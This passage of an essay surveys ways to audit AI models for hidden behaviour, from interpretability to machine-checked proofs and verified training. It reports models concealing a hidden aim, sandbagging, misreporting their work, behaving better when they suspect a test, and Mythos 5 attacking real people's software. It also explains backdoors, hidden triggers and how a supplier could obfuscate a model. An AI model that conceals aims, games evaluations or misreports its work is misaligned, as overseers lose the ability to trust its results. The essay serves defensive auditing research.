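Ordinary conversation with the model revealed odd habits but not their cause. When an auditor asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it answered vaguely that chocolate added depth of flavour. Auditors learned more by writing the start of the model's answer themselves, wording it as the model's private plan for what to leave out. The model sometimes continued by writing that it should not mention reward models.

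Anthropic also had the model write both sides of a conversation. Its secrecy training had covered only the assistant's side, and when it wrote the user's side, it sometimes asked about the secret. This method worked only occasionally, but having the model narrate what the assistant was doing worked much better.

The best team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the outputs of a model's neurons (small units that each produce one number) into a longer list of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for one concept. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked up the training texts that most strongly activated the same features as the sentence did. One feature led the team to the documents about reward models.

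Anthropic then found a simpler explanation for what had looked like reading the model's unspoken thoughts. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence found the documents just as well. The autoencoder did have an advantage in a harder case, when the auditor started from the model's recipe for an omelette with chocolate in it. Searching for similar text found only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched those features on and off and confirmed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

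The game was easier than most real audits would be. The auditors knew that something was wrong, and a small set of documents explained all of it. Those documents also made the model unusually likely to reveal the errors. Given an empty prompt, it revealed information about them in 2.4% of its outputs, and one researcher estimated that the rate would have been about zero if the documents had been part of the model's initial training. The game also lacked a control model with no hidden aim, so it could not measure how often the teams would raise a false alarm. A customer who buys a commercial model is usually in the same position as the team that failed.

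### Later games and automatic auditors

Auditing games have since covered other kinds of concealment. In December 2025, UK AISI published one that compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. Sandbagging is hard to detect because an auditor can't tell from a low score alone whether a model is weak or holding back.

Automatic tools can now do part of an auditor's work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had gained hidden behaviours through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. These included models with planted backdoors and models that had picked up bad behaviour indirectly from their training. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the model before fine-tuning, and used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to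 help choose which neurons to examine. They report that the neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

The comparison needs a trusted earlier version of the model, like the golden chip that hardware inspectors want. An auditor can often get one if the supplier started from a model with public weights. A supplier that trained its model from scratch could refuse to hand over the earlier version, or could have planted the behaviour before that version existed.

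Automatic graders can be useful when a model gives a convincing but false account of its work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The graders marked some runs as cheating, but the model's account was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the graders were faulty. A closer look showed that the graders were right. The model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

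Before relying on an AI auditor, a customer would want to know how often it misses hidden aims and how often it reports them in models that have none. Those rates should come from tests on models whose makers were trying to defeat the auditor, since one that catches clumsy concealment might miss a careful supplier's work.

### Two models that agree on every test

An auditor who can't look inside a model has to judge it by its behaviour, which is risky if the model can recognise a test. Take two imaginary coding models, one honest and the other not:

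| Request | Honest model | Dishonest model |
|---|---|---|
| Any request that looks like a test | Safe code | Safe code |
| Any request that looks like real work | Safe code | Code with a hidden password |

If every test looks like a test, both models pass them all. For any set of test results D,

P(D | honest) = P(D | dishonest)

By Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations can't change their relative odds. If honest and dishonest models are equally likely to produce perfect test results, an auditor who initially thinks a model is 99 times as likely to be honest as dishonest should think the same after a million perfect results.

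A theorem in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) concerns models that are "evaluation-aware", meaning that their behaviour depends on some signal Z that carries information about the testing procedure E, written I(Z; E) > 0. The signal can be imperfect, such as a fictional company name or a task that is tidier than real work. The theorem says that passing a finite set of tests shows only that a model is one of those that would pass, and some of those may behave very differently elsewhere. It assumes that such models can exist and that the auditor sees only behaviour.

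Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when the prompt openly indicated an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt indicated it indirectly. Ordinary training on examples was enough to produce this. The experiment shows that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is hard to expose, because an auditor could have caught this particular model by rewording the tests.

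Testing is still useful despite the theorem, as Santos-Grueiro stresses. A failed test reveals bad behaviour, and tests can measure how reliably a model complies under the conditions they cover. The Volkswagen case suggests a way round the problem, because the road tests worked when the software did not detect that it was being tested. An auditor of an AI model could copy requests from real use or inspect a random sample of finished work. With finished work, there is no test for the model to detect, but some harm may already have happened.

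### A model that suspects it is being tested

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that leading models often consider whether they are being evaluated. 凤凰网 reports that a pre-release version did so in 96% of runs in one test of its alignment, meaning whether it would behave as its makers intended.

The 96% figure covers only tests, so it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell tests from real use. The thought that it might be in a test would carry no information if it also occurred in 96% of real jobs, but would be a strong signal if it occurred in only 1% of them. The model can also consider that possibility without believing it or acting on it.

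Even a good signal would not hide frequent misbehaviour. Suppose that a model misbehaved in every run in which it did not suspect a test, and that suspicion arose independently in 96% of test runs. Its chance of getting through 100 runs without exposing itself would be

0.96^100 ≈ 0.017

or about 2%. But if it misbehaved in only one unsuspecting run in a thousand, the same 100 tests would catch it about 0.4% of the time. A cautious model could do better still by misbehaving only when it was confident that the work was real.

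There is separate evidence that suspecting a test affects what these models do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own audit, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript and a judge scored it. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders can't correct the other test results for the effect.

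In one experiment, peralice added a line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The results came from a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They fit the pattern in Santos-Grueiro's argument, because the model looks best when the test is easiest to recognise.

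Suspicion of being tested can also accompany worse behaviour. During a security test in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people who had no part in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, since the model may be behaving well because of that suspicion.

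Auditors could try to remove a model's suspicion that it is being tested, instead of designing a perfectly realistic test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to steer it during tests. Steering means changing the network's internal activity while it runs. For example, an auditor could weaken the model's representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. This requires the developer's cooperation, and it works only if the auditor has found the right part of the activity to change.

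### What ordinary training leaves readable

If training scrambled networks as thoroughly as cryptographic obfuscation scrambles programs, access to their internals would help auditors very little. For several years many researchers feared something close to this, because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones. Anthropic's auditors used an autoencoder in 2025 to deal with this overlap.

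In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that this fear was mostly mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles" because they can do different jobs. It estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. One neuron, for instance, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

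The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses an investigator includes. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and warns against treating the number as precise. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 put the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%, so much of the difference must come from better tools, newer models and a different measure.

Stronger evidence comes from predicting what neurons will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a related model and write a short description of each. Given only a description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. The descriptions were less complete as a basis for simulating a neuron's output word by word, which reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the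 neuron off. Some neurons had several unrelated functions.

In November, Anthropic published a study of the same question, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases pushes the output towards the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

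These results are good evidence that ordinary training doesn't obfuscate a network as thoroughly as cryptography could. In the Alignment Research Center's rewritten backdoor circuit, no gate behaved unusually when the backdoor activated, whereas most trained neurons have functions that a person or an AI can identify.

### Readable parts and the whole network

A network with readable neurons can still be unreadable as a whole, as Barak's ten-line program about prime numbers is on a tiny scale.

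inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how much there would be to read. For each token a model processed, the study kept only the most active neurons and found how many it needed to stop the model's prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5%, against 37.9%). But it had so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If a description of each took 15 words, an auditor would have more than four million words to read about a single token, before considering how the neurons affect one another.

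Auditors have less to read when their question is narrower. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour. Auditors who have already seen a model do something suspicious can look for the neurons responsible, as in the omelette case, but without a suspicious behaviour to start from, they don't know which neurons to look for.

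The descriptions also depend on the text that researchers use to write them. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one purpose of this research was to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen. A neuron that detects a secret trigger might stay inactive on every passage in a research collection, so its description would omit that function. Tigges and colleagues partly address this, because their agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This method might expose a simple trigger phrase, but it would not produce a valid digital signature if the trigger required one.

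The unexplained remainder is also large enough to hide something in. In a model with a million neurons and two poles per neuron, 2% would be 40,000 poles.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team spent most of its history trying to explain whole models by breaking networks into components and describing how they interact. The team has since moved away from that goal and gives more attention to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model doesn't write down and tracing the causes of incidents. It made this change partly because such work is in urgent demand, so the change doesn't imply that full understanding is impossible.

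### Scrambling a model after training

All these studies examined networks whose makers had no reason to confuse the reader. A supplier could train a model normally and then rewrite it. Shone and Dunlap explain that a neuron adds its activation, a single number a, times a fixed list of numbers to the signal passing through the network. Suppose that the list is (3, 0). The supplier could replace the neuron with two copies that activate on exactly the same inputs but add different lists:

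a × (8, −7) + a × (−5, 7) = a × (3, 0)

The model's answers would not change, but an auditor who described each copy separately would get two misleading descriptions. This version is easy to undo, because the auditor can find the copies by their identical input weights and add their output weights together. The supplier could then try a less obvious rewrite, as with code obfuscators. Each extra neuron makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

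Changes made after training can also mislead an auditor, even if nobody intends this. Developers sometimes use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been made to forget material on cyberattacks in this way. Most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. A test of such a model's answers could therefore wrongly suggest that the knowledge was gone. Examining the models' neurons helped to show how the methods had hidden it, but the developers had not tried to disguise those neurons.

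## Making the supplier prove what the product does

An auditor who tries to understand an obfuscated program is redoing work the supplier has already done, since the supplier has the readable version. Customers and regulators can instead require the supplier to provide a mathematical proof that the product obeys certain rules. The auditor then needs only a small program that checks the proof line by line. The auditor doesn't have to understand the product or trust the supplier, and the check works the same whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

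### How code can carry a proof

George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in 1996 and called it proof-carrying code. They first applied it to packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an operating system passes on. Suppose a customer's rule is that a program must never read outside the list it receives, and the supplier delivers this function:

```python
def total(prices):
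    t, i = 0, 0
    while i < len(prices):
        t += prices[i]
        i += 1
    return t
```

The exchange could go as follows:

1. The supplier attaches a loop invariant, which is a fact that holds every time the loop begins another round. Here it is i ≥ 0.
2. The customer's own software works out from the code which statements must be true for the invariant to hold and the program to obey the rule. There are three. At the start, 0 ≥ 0. If i ≥ 0 and i is less than the list's length, then position i is inside the list. If i ≥ 0, then i + 1 ≥ 0.
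3. The supplier, who can work out the same statements in advance, attaches a proof of each.
4. The customer's checker goes through the proofs and accepts or rejects the program.

These three statements cover lists of every length. If somebody alters the code on its way to the customer, step 2 will usually produce different statements, and the proofs won't match them. If the proofs still match, the altered program also satisfies the rule.

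Finding the right invariant for a long program can take great ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) therefore considers writing proofs one of the best uses for language models. If a model writes nonsense, it does no harm, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again.

### What proofs cost now

Proofs used to take too much work for nearly all software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output does what the source code specifies. It took about three person-years. The seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, and *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 200,000 lines of proof for its 8,700 lines of C, or 23 for every line of code.

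AI has made some proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work in a few weeks with Theorem, a company that specialises in such proofs.

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on semi-random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into specifications that cover every input up to a certain size. For 239 test programs, Claude proved that all of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB lead to a normal exit, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer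 wrote into the code).

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs assume each program runs on a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V chip. It adds that they cover only the ways the tests call the libraries, and that Claude could not prove every target. Failed attempts were still useful, because a program that can crash cannot be proved crash-free. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

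The comparison with seL4 exaggerates the fall in cost. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whereas a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. In one part of the Anthropic project, Claude came closer to the seL4 result by proving that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

In November, Google DeepMind also checked for more than crashes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents prove security properties of the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. One such property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proofs cover a small command-line program linked to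 Signal's library, not the whole library. They exclude key generation and assume the underlying cryptography is sound.

| System | Property proved | Lines of proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert compiler | Output does what the source specifies | 42,000 | 3 person-years |
| seL4 kernel | Code does what its specification requires | 200,000 | 20 person-years |
| 239 library test programs | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | 180 million | A few weeks |
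| Signal messaging program | Secrecy and authenticity of messages | 6.5 million | 4 weeks |

The last two entries for effort are elapsed time, which leaves out how many people and how much computing each project needed.

These programs ran on RISC-V chips or the ARM chips common in phones. Many desktop computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof to cover an entire x86 Linux program of a common kind.

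### A sorting routine that loses the data

A proof covers only the properties in the specification. Suppose a customer orders a function that sorts numbers, and specifies that the output must be in order:

out[0] ≤ out[1] ≤ out[2] ≤ …

This function meets the specification:

```python
def sort(numbers):
    return []
```

If the customer requires only that a sorting function's output be in order, the supplier can prove the function correct even if it discards the data and returns an empty list, because an empty list is in order. Requiring the output to be as long as the input doesn't help much, because a function that turns [3, 1, 2] into [0, 0, 0] would still pass. The customer also has to require that each number appear as often in the output as in the input. Every input then has exactly one acceptable output, which for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3].

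The gap reopens if the function sorts customer records by age, because it can put people of the same age in any order. Ten people aged 40 can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough to carry a secret 21-bit message to anyone who sees the list. The customer can prevent this by requiring tied records to stay in their original order, but has to think of the problem first. Neither specification would stop the function from sending a copy of the list somewhere else.

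The same rule applies to hidden triggers. The backdoored version of `is_balanced` returns True for one secret string of 77 digits. It never crashes on a string of digits, so it would pass if the supplier only had to prove that it doesn't crash. But the two sums are unequal for the secret string, so no valid proof could show that the function returns True exactly when they are equal. Requiring a proof of the complete specification therefore rules out a trigger that an auditor would never find by testing, and this works even if the supplier has obfuscated the code.

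The bank can't write a complete specification for its loan classifier, because nobody knows the right decision for every possible applicant. But it can specify narrower rules, such as that asking for more money never turns a rejection into an approval. That rule would exclude a trigger that works by raising the amount requested, but not one hidden in the spelling of an address.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the properties they have proved. Keles compares a program to a car, where the database is like the engine, whose job engineers can define exactly, and the user interface is like the seat, for which no formula exists.

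### What the auditor still has to read

The auditor can leave millions of lines of proof to the checker, but somebody has to read the specification and the model of the machine. In the Signal project these came to about 26,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks.

A dishonest supplier would have good reason to hide a gap in the specification. A theorem that begins "if the input has fewer than zero characters" is true of every program, and the supplier could spread an equally impossible condition over several definitions in a long file. It is safer for the customer or regulator to write the specification. They can also test it, as DeepMind's team did by restoring two old bugs to the Signal code. Machine-checked proofs then showed that each bug violated one of the security theorems, so those theorems were not true of every program.

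AI is less help with writing specifications than with writing proofs. Succinct, a company that builds cryptographic proof software, used Claude to formalise a mathematical paper. Its report, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, says that the definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than the proofs. Most of the time went on revising Claude's definitions until a human auditor could read them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models. An auditor who demands a proof therefore still needs legible writing, but less of it. If the customer wrote the specification, it also contains no trade secrets.

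The checker could also have a bug. Kleppmann thinks it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because checkers are small and themselves verified. Keles is more cautious, and notes that when people discuss new proofs in the Lean system, they now consider whether a language model exploited a flaw in its checker. An auditor who distrusts the supplier can reduce the risk by running a second checker that somebody else wrote.

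### Why the proof should come before the obfuscation

An auditor could try to write a missing proof, but illegible code makes this harder. The flattened function `q` shown earlier checks in one round of its loop whether any digits remain and reads the digit in the next. To prove that it never reads outside the string, the auditor needs an invariant that includes both i ≥ 0 and the fact that i is less than the string's length whenever `s` is 0. A program with 50 flattened steps could need a separate fact for each step.

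In *Dissect-and-Restore*, Wang, Guanciale and colleagues (2025) measured how the structure of code affects an AI's ability to prove it correct. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 22 programs with specifications they had checked by hand. When the model just retried after seeing the checker's error messages, it proved 15. The researchers then had an AI split each program into pieces with at most one loop each, prove the pieces, and carry the proofs back to the original code. This raised the total to 19. All of the gain came from the 10 programs with one loop inside another, where the number proved rose from 6 to 10. On the other 12 programs it stayed at 9.

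Small mismatches between code and specification can also stop a proof. In one example, the code summed a list from left to right, while the specification summed it from right to left. The totals are obviously equal, but the checker needed a separate proof of that.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 is far behind the models of late 2026, which have proved facts about compiled code much less readable than any of these programs. Illegibility therefore makes a later proof harder but does not rule it out. But when an auditor fails to find a proof, the reason could be hidden behaviour or just difficult code. If the supplier must provide the proof, the auditor can reject a product that comes without one, without finding out which.

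The supplier can avoid the difficulty by proving the readable version correct and then obfuscating it with a tool that provably preserves behaviour. Sandrine Blazy and Alix Trieu built such a tool for control-flow flattening in 2016, using CompCert. A similar approach helps with code that is hard to read for innocent reasons. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that cryptographic code rarely looks like the algorithm in a published standard, because programmers optimise it for speed and security. Microsoft uses machine-checked proofs to show that the code implements that algorithm.

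### Proving something about a secret program

A proof of what a program does often reveals how it works, because the proof's invariants record what each part is for. A supplier who obfuscated a product to keep its methods from rivals will not want to publish such a proof. With a zero-knowledge proof, the supplier can instead convince the customer that a statement about the product is true without revealing anything else.

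The classic example uses a network of points joined by links. The supplier wants to show, without revealing its colouring, that it can colour the points using only three colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour.

1. The supplier swaps the three colours around at random and seals each point's colour in a digital envelope, which it can't alter afterwards.
2. The customer picks one link.
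3. The supplier opens the envelopes at its two ends, and the customer checks that the colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

In each round the customer sees only two different colours, and the colours are randomly shuffled between rounds, so the customer learns nothing about the whole colouring. If the network has 100 links and the supplier has no valid colouring, at least one link must fail, so each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing the lie. The supplier's chance of passing 2,000 rounds is then at most 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion.

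Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1986 that, if one-way functions exist, this works for any statement with an efficiently checkable proof. It works because a computer can convert any such statement into a colouring problem. One such statement is "this sealed program has a proof of safety that the checker accepts". Modern systems use faster methods, and the supplier can publish a single proof that anyone can check.

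The customer also has to know that the sealed program is the one in use, because the supplier could prove one program safe and run another. Customers who receive a copy can compare its cryptographic fingerprint with the sealed version's. If the program stays on the supplier's servers, each answer needs its own zero-knowledge proof that the sealed program produced it.

These methods still handle only fairly small tasks. Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh built zkPi, a system that shows in zero knowledge that somebody has a valid Lean proof. In 2024 it handled 14% of the theorems in Lean's main mathematics library within 4.5 minutes each. Most of those theorems are tiny compared with the 600,000 lines that Claude wrote for a typical library test. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that year that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter language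 model in under 15 minutes, although the run itself takes about a second. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would need to be hundreds of times faster before a supplier could attach a proof to every answer.

The software that produces such proofs is also complicated. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) discusses a bug in one such system, which Succinct built to prove that programs have run correctly. Succinct and a partner had set out to verify the system's core components in Lean, and their proofs covered some parts of it.

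### Proving how a model was trained

Nobody can write a complete specification for a language model, but a customer can demand evidence of how the supplier made it. Verified training shows that a model came from an agreed procedure, data and set of random numbers. A simple version works like this:

1. Before training, the supplier publishes fingerprints of its code and data.
2. The supplier seals a secret random number, the customer sends another, and the two together determine every random choice in training. Neither side can control the result.
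3. During training, the supplier regularly saves the weights and publishes a fingerprint of each saved version.
4. The auditor reruns some stretches of the training, chosen at random, and checks that the results match.

The second step defeats the random Fourier features backdoor, which needs the supplier to choose the random numbers. The fourth step can miss tampering that affects only a small part of training. If training has 1,000 stretches and the auditor reruns 50, a supplier who tampered with 100 of them would almost certainly be caught, but one who tampered with a single stretch would escape 95% of the time. To rule that out, the auditor has to rerun everything or get a proof that covers every step of training.

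Rerunning training is also technically awkward because computers round numbers, so the order of the arithmetic affects the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and the differences grow over thousands of steps. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh worked around this problem and exactly reproduced the training of GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on different types of chip.

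Zero-knowledge proofs of training would let the supplier keep its data and weights secret, but they take far more computation. In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 104 days. The customer could check the proof in about a seventh of a second.

Even perfect evidence of this kind doesn't show that a model is safe. If the agreed data contains poisoned examples that teach a backdoor, a model trained faithfully on that data will learn the backdoor.

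### Inspection behind closed doors

Suppliers can also let inspectors examine a product in a secured facility and take away only an agreed report. Since 2010 Britain has had such a centre for equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, with security-cleared staff who could read the source code. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was not repeatable, so the inspectors could not be sure that the code they had read was the code running in British networks.

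In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how rival states could check each other's largest AI projects, which use thousands of chips for months. Cryptographic proofs are far from practical at that scale. Baker and colleagues propose six kinds of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that record power use and similar signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A small computing centre that both sides had physically secured could rerun parts of the declared work without exposing the models or data.

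Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical measures until research advances considerably. Whistleblower programmes could start soon, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

### Training models to write answers that others can check

Many AI outputs have no formal specification, so no proof checker can judge them. A developer can instead train a model to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Cem Anil and colleagues proposed training a prover against a verifier in a 2021 paper. In 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the idea to language models using school-level mathematics problems.

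1. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a written solution was correct.
2. They trained a much larger model to play two roles. In its "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its "sneaky" role it earned a reward for wrong solutions that did the same.
3. They retrained the verifier on solutions of both kinds, and repeated the process.

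Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. People with little time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements. When the researchers rewarded a model only for right answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

However, the model trained only for correctness got more answers right than the helpful one, a difference the researchers called a legibility tax. A supplier competing on accuracy would therefore have a reason to skip training for legibility. In 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proposed a way to reduce the tax in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. One model learns only to solve the problem, and a second learns to rewrite its solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. Like the rewritten reasoning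 traces described earlier, the rewritten solution may not show how the first model reached its answer.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day extended the approach to checking code, with a weak verifier questioning stronger but untrusted models about whether a program is correct. All these methods need training problems with known answers, which are easier to find for school mathematics than for large commercial programs. Unlike Lean's checker, a learned verifier can also be persuaded to accept a wrong answer. In OpenAI's experiment, people got worse at spotting the sneaky model's mistakes as training went on, so a supplier who ran the same process and shipped the sneaky version would be supplying a model trained to write convincing errors.
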